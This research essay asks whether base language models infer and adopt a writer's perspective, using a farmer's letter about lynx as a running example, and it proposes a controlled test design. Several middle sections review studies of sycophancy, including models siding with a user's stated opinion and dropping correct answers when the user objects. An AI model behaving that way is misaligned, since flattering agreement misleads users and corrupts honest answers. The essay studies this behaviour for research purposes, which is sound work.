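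A model can retain what it has learned about a population after post-training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model can correctly state that 70 percent of people choose one answer and 30 percent the other, but when it answers as one respondent at a time, its answers do not match those proportions. A base model's answers are sampled from its probabilities, so if those probabilities are right, repeated sampling reproduces the distribution whether or not the model can describe it.

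The 2025 interview study gives an idea of how large the difference in spread can be. It included GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model, which reasoned step by step about each narrator before answering. GPT-4o's gap in the ratings of Democrats was 1.26, close to the human 1.63. However, its effect size, the gap divided by the standard deviation of the answers, was 3.63, compared with 2.21 for people. Dividing the gap by the effect size gives the standard deviation:

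| Respondents | Gap | Effect size | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.63 | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 1.26 | 3.63 | 0.35 |
| Mixtral-8x22B base, interviews | 1.26 | 1.36 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-Small base, interviews | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

The Democrats and Republicans simulated by GPT-4o agreed with their own side far more than real partisans do. Those simulated by the base models varied more than real partisans, as one would expect if an interview had only partly established who was speaking. The GPT-4o simulations also used a different method, so the table does not isolate the effect of post-training.

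### How long the speaker lasts

Kang and colleagues' 2026 experiments test one reply at a time. Before each reply, the model sees the real conversation up to that point, so its earlier mistakes do not carry over. This makes the comparison fair, but the experiments do not measure how long a base model can keep imitating a speaker when it continues from its own text. Kang and colleagues do warn that base models can lose track of a speaker.

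In the interviews, a base model might write that the narrator grew up in California, and later that the narrator has always lived in another state. It might also break off to credit someone for a sound effect, or continue with computer code. In the 2025 study, a second, instruction-tuned model checked every answer for contradictions and stray text, and the base model tried again if an answer failed. With this filter, the distance from human answers fell by 41 percent for Democrats and 54 percent for Republicans. The stories with and without the filter came from the same kind of model, so consistency seems to matter a good deal for binding.

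The two kinds of error have different explanations. A credit for a sound effect could plausibly appear below an interview on a web page, so the model may have correctly predicted that the speaker had finished, even though the researchers wanted more. The contradiction about California is a failure to use evidence still in the prompt. An ideal reader would not lose track of a speaker's views so easily. Starting from even odds, if each hostile sentence about lynx doubles the odds that the writer is hostile, ten of them make the odds 1,024 to 1, and one stray friendly sentence only lowers them to 512 to 1. A base model that switches to a friendly writer after one such sentence is giving too much weight to recent text.

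To reduce such errors, Kang and colleagues propose a tandem model, in which a base model suggests several replies and an instruction-tuned model picks one without changing it. For Mistral-Small, this reduced the distance between model and human three-turn sequences of dialogue acts from 0.33 to 0.28. On MultiWOZ, it raised Mistral-Small's MAUVE score from 0.67 to 0.87 but lowered the Qwen3-14B base model's from 0.71 to 0.40. The tandem scores reflect both models, not the base model alone.

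### Knowledge, actions and character

To simulate a speaker convincingly, a model must also reproduce what the speaker doesn't know or gets wrong. A model can follow the farmer's belief that lynx hunt in packs because it is in the prompt, but it is harder to infer mistakes that the prompt doesn't mention, such as how far he thinks a lynx roams. Kang and colleagues write that base and instruction-tuned models both struggle to "unknow" what they know. Base models do reproduce many typical human errors, including wrong ways of solving a problem, but usually less often than people make them. This matters most when the speaker is a child or a student, whose misunderstandings may be the reason for the simulation. Kang and colleagues are exploring the use of a supervising model that estimates how likely such a person is to know a fact, and makes the base model try again without that fact the appropriate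 share of the time.

Predicting behavior raises a different problem, because text records what people say about their behavior. For example, a farmer might write that he is going to a meeting on Thursday. A base model can learn from web text how people like him announce their plans, but much less about how often they stay home. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend asking a simulated person what they have just done instead of what they will do. Argyle and colleagues' voting prompt was already in the past tense, but they compared the model's answers with respondents' own reports, which may also be inaccurate.

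Finally, according to Kang and colleagues, the personality traits that base models report for their simulated speakers correlate more strongly than they do in real people. They suggest that the training text contains too little evidence about how traits combine. A model can learn how a kind of speaker describes one trait from examples of that trait, but to learn how two traits go together it needs examples of the pair, and 1,000 descriptive words make almost 500,000 pairs.

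If a model overstates the correlation between attitudes, the perspective it adopts could look more complete than the evidence supports. Suppose half of all farmers distrust the ministry, half distrust the school council, and the correlation between the two attitudes is 0.3. Then 65 percent of farmers distrust both or neither. If the model behaves as though the correlation were 0.6, that share rises to 80 percent among the farmers it simulates, and it will too often extend the letter-writer's distrust of the ministry to the school council.

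Moon and colleagues measured how consistently people and respondents simulated by base models answered related survey questions, using Cronbach's alpha, which rises as answers correlate more strongly. On food and medicine, people scored 0.78 and the simulated respondents 0.65 to 0.73. On AI and human enhancement, people scored 0.83 and the simulated respondents 0.60 to 0.76. The simulated respondents were less consistent than people in these opinions, even though base models' speakers described their own personalities too consistently.

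## Whose view is adopted when the text has several speakers

The sheep farmer's letter already contains two views of the lynx. The man from the ministry says that the farmer will hardly notice them, and the farmer doesn't believe it. A model that tracks speakers should be able to continue with either view, depending on whose words come next:

| The letter goes on | Whose words come next | What would fit |
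|---|---|---|
| At the meeting the man from the ministry stood up and said, " | The official's, as the farmer reports them | A case for the release |
| He sat down, and I | The farmer's | Hostility to the release |
| A note from the editor: our correspondent is mistaken about | The editor's | A correction, for example that lynx hunt alone |

The quotation is harder to predict than it looks, because the farmer chooses which of the official's words to repeat. A plausible quotation supports the release and perhaps also makes the official sound foolish. Predicting it therefore requires keeping the two speakers' views apart while still accounting for how the speakers are connected.

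### Narrators and characters

Andreas's story about Pat and the vacuum chamber tests whether a model can represent differing views, but only in the version where the narrator corrects Pat's prediction. In the version where Pat is a physicist, Pat agrees with the narrator, so a model with a single view of the experiment could write the same text. Even the correction is weak evidence, because textbooks often present a naive prediction and then correct it, and the model may have followed that pattern.

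In another of Andreas's samples, Syd eats the lunch that Lou left in the freezer at work, then refills the lunchbox from the vending machine so that Lou won't notice. The plan depends on Syd knowing something that Lou doesn't, but it is a poor plan, since Lou would presumably recognise food from a vending machine. Like the story about Pat, this sample comes from an instruction-tuned model.

In a story generated by a base model, Linda asks David for a reference without knowing that he is her rival. Marks and colleagues argue that the model has to represent the story's implied author as well as its two characters. Linda never shows any knowledge of David's plan, but the passage states outright that she doesn't know, and it ends before she has to act. A harder test would continue the story to the next morning. The model would have kept Linda's knowledge separate from the narrator's if she thanked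 David for the reference, but not if she accused him of betrayal without having found anything out.

### The dispute over agreement with the user

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with whatever view the user expresses, provides larger tests than these single illustrative stories. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) uses prompts in which a person labelled "Human" gives a short biography and an opinion, then asks whether the other speaker agrees with a related claim. It scores the answer the model gives after the label "Assistant". *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (2023) describes the three sets of questions: natural language processing (32 surveys and 32 invented identities), philosophy (109 topics and 9 identities) and politics (17 topics and 58 identities).

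These prompts contain no information about the Assistant's views. If a model treated the speakers' views as separate and expected strangers to agree half the time, it would choose the user's side on about half the items. Perez and colleagues found that Anthropic's larger models, of up to 52 billion parameters, strongly favoured the user's side. They found about as much agreement in models with no reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards answers people prefer, which suggested that the behaviour came from pretraining.

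The pseudonymous AI researcher nostalgebraist thought this odd, because a base model has no basis for predicting confidently that an unknown Assistant shares the user's opinion. In 2023 nostalgebraist reran the questions about natural language processing on OpenAI's models. A commenter added a figure for GPT-4-base, based on 1,000 items.

| Model | Type | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | Base | 53.7% |
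| davinci-002 | Base | 53.5% |
| GPT-4-base | Base | 56.7% |
| text-davinci-003 (an earlier, quicker run) | Instruction-tuned | 93% |

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the rerun as showing that OpenAI's base models were not sycophantic, or only very slightly so.

Google's base models behaved more like Anthropic's. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave Perez and colleagues' questions to PaLM models. Agreement with the user's opinion rose by 19.8 percent from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion-parameter model, and by another 10 percent at 540 billion. When the researchers removed the user's opinion from the prompt, the models no longer favoured the answers that had matched it, so those answers were not simply the popular ones.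 Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may just be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion.

### What could explain the different results

The two tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models used different scores, but this does not explain the gap between their results. Perez and colleagues counted how often the user's answer was the more probable one, whereas nostalgebraist averaged its probability. Counting can make a mild tendency to agree look extreme. If people who talk online agree 60 percent of the time, and a model accurately gives the user's answer a probability of 0.6 on every item, the average is 60 percent but the count is 100 percent. However, when nostalgebraist also scored the OpenAI results by counting, the numbers hardly changed.

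The wording of the prompt doesn't explain it either. Perez and colleagues began the Assistant's turn with "I believe the best answer is", which nostalgebraist had left out. With these words restored, davinci's agreement rose to 56.7 percent and davinci-002's fell to 52.6 percent.

Some readers suspected that Anthropic's "zero-step" model was not a true base model. In earlier work, before reinforcement learning, Anthropic had trained models to behave as if they had just read fourteen conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. A model trained this way might well predict that the Assistant would agree with the user. Ethan Perez, the paper's lead author, replied that its models had not been trained this way. The model is not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can test it.

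Size alone cannot be the reason, since davinci has 175 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Anthropic's largest model in the test. The reason could be a difference in training text. Perez and colleagues thought their result might come from discussion sites such as Reddit, where people with similar views talk to each other. OpenAI's corpora presumably contained such discussions too, but nobody can compare the amounts without access to both companies' data.

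The lettered answers may also be a cause, since a strong preference for one letter can hide a preference for an answer, as in the survey tests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of this from a related test, which asked base models for one-word verdicts on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. SmolLM3 3B sided with the writer 0.2 percent of the time and Olmo 3 7B 99.7 percent, because each model gave the same verdict on nearly every post. A weaker preference for one letter could have hidden some agreement in the OpenAI models. Running each item with its answers in both orders would show whether it did.

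### Repetitions on open base models

Yang and colleagues also repeated Perez and colleagues' test on three open base models. They had each model answer every item three times in free text, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer sided with the user. They discarded answers that took no clear side.

| Base model | Agreement before post-training | Agreement after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.7% |
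| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.1% | 93.5% |

So at least some base models, including small ones, lean towards the user. But these models are recent, and assistant-like text in their training data may have contributed. Olmo 3's mid-training, for instance, included instruction data.

The prompts also don't specify who is answering. In one item, Mark introduces himself as a researcher and gives his opinion of interpretability research. The prompt continues with "Do you agree or disagree", lists two options and ends with "Answer:", with no label for a second speaker. A base model could reasonably continue this as a questionnaire that Mark is filling in, in which case his own opinion is the correct answer. Some of the 72 percent may therefore be ordinary perspective adoption, with Mark as the only speaker. Yang and colleagues could test this by running the same items with "Assistant:"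 or another person's name in place of "Answer:".

Yao and colleagues used factual questions and a finer measure of influence. They put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" above a multiple-choice question that the model would otherwise get right, where B was a wrong answer. They measured how much the sentence reduced the correct answer's lead over B, in log-odds. As a control, they used "One of the listed options is B", which expresses no view about which answer is correct.

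Across base and post-trained models, the control sentence alone had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim, so much of the apparent deference is a response to seeing the letter. In the four base models, a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time" had about as much effect as the control sentence. A professor's claim, or the user's own opinion, added about 1 to the log-odds, enough to move an even choice to 73 percent. Base models therefore give some weight to who is speaking. This is sensible on a factual question, because a professor's answer is evidence about the right one, and a model can use that evidence without adopting the professor's view.

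*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares how attention heads in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B respond to an inserted sentence giving a wrong answer. The ten strongest early heads in the instruction-tuned model have an average effect of 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model. Post-training seems to strengthen an effect that already exists. But the inserted sentence names no speaker, so these heads may carry a claim from one part of the text to another without recording whose claim it is.

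### When the second speaker has already answered

A clearer test gives the second speaker a view to defend. Yao and colleagues let the model answer and then had the user object, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models they could measure gave up 20 percent or fewer of their answers in almost every group of questions, and almost none of the answers they held most firmly. The post-trained models gave up more than half of the answers they held loosely. When the user named an alternative, the base Llama 3.1 model switched to it about half the time, however firm its answer had been, while the base Mistral model kept its firmest answers.

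Yao and colleagues conclude that pretraining causes models to follow a claim in the prompt, while post-training causes them to give way to an objection. This would reconcile the studies that found sycophancy in base models with those that attributed it to post-training. The disagreement between Perez and colleagues and nostalgebraist, who ran the same kind of test on different base models, would remain.

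Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found a less clear division. They examined 741 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training) from 30 series of open models. Each prompt describes an action and includes a verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", that the researchers wrote for the Assistant. The user then states an opinion, objects, or says something neutral, and the model gives the Assistant's second verdict. In most series, models already deferred to the user before post-training.

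Olmo 3 7B helps test whether assistant dialogues cause the agreement. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, it reversed the Assistant's verdict 46 percent of the time after a neutral remark. The earlier verdict had little influence, since with two possible verdicts the rate would be 50 percent if it had none. An opposing opinion from the user raised the rate by 24 points, to about 70 percent. Soon after the developers introduced mid-training text that included instruction data, the increase due to the user's opinion rose to 59 points.

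But when the prompt contained no earlier verdict, the user's influence hardly changed at that stage. That version is closer to Perez and colleagues' test, so the result is evidence against assistant dialogues as the explanation for their finding. The effect of instruction data in conversation also varies. Apertus v1 8B was pretrained partly on instruction-style sources, yet it gave way to the user relatively little until post-training.

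### Two readings of agreement

If a base model favours the user's opinion in a turn that clearly belongs to someone else, it may be giving the second speaker the user's perspective, as if the user were still writing. Or it may distinguish the speakers but have learned that people who talk to each other online tend to agree, as Perez and colleagues suggested. In that case, a reply on a hill farmers' forum is likely to be hostile to lynx because of who visits the forum.

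A single agreement score cannot distinguish these readings. Let $q$ be the share of such conversations in which the second person really does agree, and let $m$ be the probability that the model continues with the first speaker's view regardless. Then

$$P(\text{agreement}) = m + (1-m)\,q.$$

If people agree half the time, a score of 72 percent requires $m = 0.44$. If they agree 72 percent of the time, $m$ is zero and the model has made no mistake. Nobody has measured $q$, the rate of agreement, for conversations like Mark's.

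Changing the kind of conversation would help show whether a model keeps the speakers apart. In a debate where only 20 percent of replies agree, a model that does so should agree 20 percent of the time, while a model with $m = 0.44$ would agree 55 percent of the time. Personal details offer another check. Two people who share Mark's opinion of interpretability research are unlikely to both be guitarists from Seattle. If mentioning Seattle in Mark's biography makes the model much more likely to write that the other speaker is from Seattle, it is mixing up the people as well as their opinions.

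Huang and Cai's result for early Olmo 3 fits the first reading better. A habit of agreeing with others might lead the Assistant to change its mind under pressure, but it doesn't explain why the Assistant's own verdict had so little influence after a neutral remark. But the model may have been poor at following a labelled dialogue, and it might do better with a letter and a signed reply. If the farmer's letter were followed by "A reply from the Lynx Trust", the prompt would give the model a good deal of information about the second speaker. The model has no such information about the Assistant in Perez and colleagues' test, so even strong agreement there would not show that it confuses the farmer with his opponents.

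## How to test for an adopted perspective

The three views differ most clearly in what they predict about subjects the prompt never mentions. A researcher could give a base model a letter about lynx, see which side the continuation takes on closing the village school, and compare that with the opinions of people who write such letters. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a base model with as little assistant text in its training data as possible.
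2. Write the prompts as ordinary documents, such as letters to a local newspaper.
3. Reveal the writer's stance on one question, then bring up a different question in words that are the same in every prompt.
4. Measure the stance on the second question from free continuations and from the probabilities of matched sentences that take opposite sides.
5. Compare the results with what real writers of such letters think about the second question.

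### The model, the document and the second question

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions on the same openings, and reports that post-training moves continuations of even ordinary prose away from human-written text. A perspective test could run both versions on the same letters. Pythia is a safe choice of base model because its corpus predates ChatGPT. But it is fairly weak, so if it fails the test, researchers should repeat the test on a newer model.

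The prompts should contain no instructions. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that models took sides strongly when a user requested a one-sided text, but much less when the user asked for information or an opinion. A researcher who requests a letter by an opponent of lynx is therefore mostly measuring how well the model follows instructions.

Each letter needs a bridging sentence, such as "The council also meets this month about the village school." This sentence should not come from a real author's letter, because one sentence can reveal a lot. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), a study of how well a model imitates bloggers, found that prompts made from a post's first sentence inflated baseline scores by 28 percentage points, and used neutral summaries instead.

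People's answers to the two questions must be correlated. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj et al., 2024) used a survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 statements from −3 (certainly false) to 3 (certainly true). The researchers grouped statements whose ratings tended to rise and fall together, gave a model one of a person's opinions, and had it predict that person's other ratings. The table shows the average error for four instruction-tuned models.

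| Model | Demographic facts only | With an opinion from an unrelated group | With an opinion from the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.70 | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 2.16 | 1.60 |

An unrelated opinion hardly helped the predictions and sometimes made them worse. *HugAgent* (2025) reports a similar result for interviews. GPT-4o inferred people's opinions correctly 74.7 percent of the time from their answers on the same subject, 58.6 percent from their answers on another subject, and 58.5 percent with no information about them. If opinions on lynx and schools were unrelated, knowing one would not help even an ideal reader predict the other.

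The questions should also share as little vocabulary as possible. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) had models predict people's votes on a debating website, and removed any earlier opinion that nearly duplicated the one to predict. Researchers could also train a simple word-association model, as Kozlowski and colleagues did. If that model places the words in letters against lynx closer to sentences for keeping the school open than to sentences for closing it, association alone could explain a positive result.

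### Two ways to read the stance

A judge labels each free continuation as for closing the school, against it, or neither. The judge should see only the continuation, so that the letter cannot influence the label. Researchers should report the share labeled "neither", since a model may change the subject more often after some letters than others.

The second measurement needs no judge. Zhang and Wu estimate a model's preference for one style over another by averaging the difference in log-probability between texts that differ only in style. The same calculation works for stance. Let $a_i$ be a sentence for keeping the school open, $b_i$ a matched sentence for closing it, and $x$ the prompt. Over $N$ pairs, the preference is

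$$D(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log p(a_i \mid x) - \log p(b_i \mid x)\right].$$

One sentence in a pair may use more common words than the other, but this affects $D$ about equally after every prompt, so it largely cancels when researchers compare prompts. The method's weakness is that researchers choose the sentences, and the model might never write anything like them. If $D$ changes with the letter but the continuations do not, the letter has changed the model's probabilities without much effect on what it usually writes.

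### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Viewpoint A opposes releasing lynx and viewpoint B supports it. Agreement is the share of continuations in favor of keeping the school open, excluding those that don't take a side.

| Prompt or group | Agreement | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral letter | 40% | −0.41 |
| Letter with viewpoint A | 70% | 0.85 |
| Letter with viewpoint B | 25% | −1.10 |
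| Letter in A's style, without A's stance | 45% | −0.20 |
| Real authors with viewpoint A | 80% | 1.39 |
| Real authors with viewpoint B | 20% | −1.39 |

The gap between the two viewpoints is 1.95 for the model and 2.77 for the real authors, so the model's gap is 70 percent of the human one. A's style alone raises the log-odds by 0.20, compared with 1.25 for the whole letter.

The 70 percent is a rate of agreement, not the model's confidence about who is writing. Suppose there are only two kinds of writer, opponents of lynx, who agree 80 percent of the time, and others, who agree 20 percent of the time. If the model gives weight $w$ to an opponent, agreement is $0.8w + 0.2(1-w)$. The results then imply a weight of 1/3 after the neutral letter, 5/6 after letter A and 1/12 after letter B. Compared with the neutral letter, letter A multiplied the odds of an opponent by 10, and letter B divided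 them by 5.5.

### Separating style from stance

The farmer and a campaigner for lynx differ in style as well as stance. Researchers who compared only the letters each would normally write could mistake an effect of style for an effect of stance, so they also need letters with the styles swapped. A supporter could write like the farmer: "I have kept sheep here for thirty-one years, and I say let them come." An opponent could write like the campaigner: "The proposed reintroduction takes no account of predation on upland flocks."

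Suppose that B's style alone lowers the log-odds by 0.20, and that the effects of style and stance add together. Agreement should then be 61 percent for A's stance in B's style and 33 percent for B's stance in A's style. The log-odds gap between the two stances shrinks from 1.95 with natural styles to 1.13 with swapped styles. Stance accounts for half the sum of these two gaps, 1.54, and style accounts for half their difference, 0.41.

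A model can be right to respond to style, because style is evidence about the writer. If real people who write like the farmer but don't mention lynx agree 45 percent of the time, a model that agrees at the same rate has inferred correctly. The surface view gains support when style affects the model's answers more than a clearly stated opposite stance does.

Such letters are difficult to make. *Does It Capture STEL?* (2021) warns that a program could appear to recognise formal style merely by rating texts about jobs as formal and texts about drinks as informal. It therefore uses paraphrases with the same content in two styles. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) applies the idea to African American and standard American English, using both texts that match in meaning, which allow more control, and texts that don't.

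*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends the method to four varieties of English, with 260 sentences in each. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, so they may differ from the dialect as people use it, although two native speakers checked them. Both dialect studies measure how a model evaluates a speaker, whereas a perspective test would measure what the model writes as that speaker.

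Zhang and Wu had ChatGPT rewrite documents in another style, and human judges found that about 95 percent of the rewrites followed the instructions. To check that the lynx letters keep their intended stance after rewriting, researchers should ask readers who don't know that stance to identify it. The rewriting model might also make every letter it rewrites sound like a chatbot, so researchers should have it paraphrase the natural letters too.

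### Other controls

A neutral letter provides a baseline for the model's agreement. Without it, researchers could attribute 70 percent agreement to letter A when the model would have agreed that often anyway. The wording of the second question can affect this baseline. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gave six chat models neutral prompts on 107 Swedish political issues, and no model mostly opposed any of the propositions. According to the study, this may be partly due to the choice and wording of the propositions. After every kind of letter, half of the bridging sentences should therefore mention closing the school and half should mention keeping it open.

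Varying the length of the letters helps to distinguish a weak default viewpoint from a strong one. As the letters get longer, agreement should level off near the real authors' 80 and 20 percent if the default is weak, but stay shifted to one side if it is strong. In the example, the model's log-odds after A and B average −0.13 and the real authors' log-odds average zero, so any remaining default is small.

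Two studies suggest which lengths to try. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model prompted as its usual assistant had high surprisal on the opening words of text in another character's voice, but the surprisal fell over several dozen tokens. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave instruction-tuned models up to 128 yes-or-no answers from a character such as a narcissist. The log-odds that the next answer would also fit the character grew in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to the data, so each new example added less than the one before. Letters of 20, 100 and 500 words would cover the range where most of the change is likely. Adding a paragraph about the weather to a short letter would show whether length matters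 when it adds no further evidence.

If the test uses real authors, the model may have memorised their opinions. The safest solution is to recruit people who write a letter about lynx, answer the question about the school, and publish neither. *InterviewSim* (2026) uses an easier check for simulations of public figures, comparing results for interviews before and after the model's training cutoff, and for people with more and less public exposure. The paper acknowledges that later interviews may repeat facts from earlier ones.

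Small changes to a prompt can also affect a model for reasons unrelated to the speaker. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models, including three base models, on survey questions with edits that hardly affect people's answers, such as typos and swapped letters. All nine changed their answers significantly in at least some tests. Adding a few typos to the lynx letters would show how much the model's output changes when the speaker stays the same. If the researchers offer a list of answers, they should present it in every order, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models favour certain letters and positions.

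When a model is used as the judge, humans need to check its labels separately for each kind of letter. Suppose the judge mislabels 10 percent of the texts on each side. Agreement rates of 70 and 25 percent become 66 and 30 percent, and the gap in log-odds shrinks from 1.95 to 1.51. If the same judge also labels texts by the real authors, their gap shrinks from 2.77 to 2.09, and the model being tested appears to recover 72 percent of it, close to the true 70 percent. Random errors therefore do little harm to the comparison. A judge that labels anything a farmer might write as opposing closure does far more harm, because it creates an effect of style that the continuations don't contain.

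### What the outcomes would mean

The table shows agreement rates, again invented, for five possible outcomes. The real authors still agree 80 percent of the time if they hold viewpoint A and 20 percent if they hold viewpoint B.

| Neutral | A's stance, A's style | A's stance, B's style | B's stance, A's style | B's stance, B's style | View favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 61% | 33% | 25% | Speaker inference, with a small effect of style |
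| 40% | 70% | 30% | 62% | 25% | Surface patterns, because agreement follows style |
| 40% | 42% | 41% | 39% | 38% | A strong default viewpoint |
| 20% | 46% | 36% | 16% | 11% | Speaker inference with a default, which is a strong one if it persists in long letters |
| 40% | 95% | 93% | 6% | 5% | Speaker inference, but with a stereotype of each side |

The result in the third row could have other causes. The model might not treat the paragraph about the school as the same person's writing, or it might follow the stance on lynx without extending it to other subjects. Researchers could check by replacing the bridging sentence with one that returns to lynx. If the continuations then match the writer's stance, the model has kept that stance but hasn't connected it with the school. This would fit the surface view, but also a narrower kind of speaker inference that is limited to the subject under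 discussion.

### How many letters, and at what temperature

Continuations of the same letter share its peculiarities, so the letter is the unit of analysis. Suppose agreement averages 70 percent but varies from letter to letter with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With $m$ letters and $k$ continuations of each, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0225 + 0.1875/k}{m}},$$

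where 0.0225 is the variance between letters and 0.1875 is the average variance within a letter. The same 1,000 continuations can give very different precision:

| Letters | Continuations of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15.1 points |
| 20 | 50 | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 points |

A researcher who treated all the continuations as independent would report a standard error of 1.4 points in every row. The effect of style in the example, an increase from 40 to 45 percent, is hard to detect. With ten continuations per letter and the same variation between letters, the standard error of that difference is about 4.2 points with 50 letters in each condition and 2.1 points with 200. Rewriting the same letters for each condition should reduce the standard error, because the researcher can then compare versions of the same letter.

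*InterviewSim* makes this kind of paired comparison across 100 people. Its permutation test randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each person's difference, repeats this 10,000 times, and counts how often the resulting average is as large as the real one. For the lynx letters, the same test would randomly keep or reverse the sign of each letter's difference.

The size of the human sample matters as much. With 50 real authors on each side, the 95 percent interval for their gap of 2.77 runs from about 1.8 to 3.8, so the model's recovery could be between 52 and 109 percent even if its own gap were known exactly. With 400 authors on each side, that range narrows to 62–80 percent.

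The sampling temperature should be 1, with no unlikely words excluded, so that the samples follow the model's probabilities. For a single choice between two words, a temperature of 0.5 would turn agreement rates of 70 and 25 percent into 84 and 10 percent. The gap in log-odds would double to 3.89, and the model would appear to recover 140 percent of the human gap. The effect on longer texts is less simple but usually in the same direction.

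### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies use some of these controls.

| Test | Models | What the prompt reveals | Controls used | Controls left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?* | Base and post-trained | A label, such as Republican | Prompt without a label; free answers; human survey; check on the judge | Stated opinion; style swaps; prompt length |
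| Kang and colleagues (2026) | Base and instruction-tuned | A real conversation so far | Natural format; real replies | Stance on an unmentioned question; neutral prompt; style swaps |
| Malone and colleagues | Instruction-tuned or distilled | Earlier opinions, demographic facts or both | Prompt with no information; near-duplicates removed; real votes | Base models; natural documents; free continuations; style swaps |
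| Bigelow and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | Up to 128 answers in character | Prompt length; equal numbers of yes and no answers | Base models; natural documents; real authors; style swaps |

Grief-Albert and colleagues come closest to the full test. They gave three base models and their post-trained versions 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey. The base models' prompts looked like interview transcripts, with the demographic label in an earlier exchange. The groups simulated by the base models differed about 70 percent as much as the real groups did, while those simulated by the post-trained models differed about twice as much as the real groups. This 70 percent compares distances between sets of answers, so it is not equivalent to the 70 percent in the worked example.

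Their study has other limitations. Two of the three base models are from the Olmo 3 family, whose mid-training included instruction data. The model that judged the answers agreed with one human expert at a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.66. If the four answers were equally common, the judge and the expert would have chosen the same one about 75 percent of the time.

Malone and colleagues did give the models a person's earlier opinions. On average, the models' F1 score for predicting that person's vote was 50.5 percent with no information, 56.0 with demographic facts, 56.5 with earlier opinions and 57.8 with both. In politics, earlier opinions were no more useful than demographic facts. The study explicitly instructed the models to predict a person's answer, so it shows that they can use such evidence when asked, but not whether a base model does so when it continues a letter.

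*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) has some of the strictest controls, but it changes the model through further training instead of a prompt. It subtracts the results of a model trained on neutral text, and repeats the analysis without test items that resemble the training text. Two language models also rated how easily a reader could infer the belief from each training sentence. Even the half of the sentences rated harder to infer it from contained some information about the belief, and no human ratings support the scores.

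Grief-Albert and colleagues could easily add a stated opinion to their test. Pew's data record each respondent's answers to many questions, so the researchers could replace the label "Republican" with a respondent's answer on one subject and measure the model's answer on another. The same data would provide the human gap for every pair of questions. The researchers would still need letters or interviews from real people to control for style, because multiple-choice answers don't show how a respondent writes or speaks.
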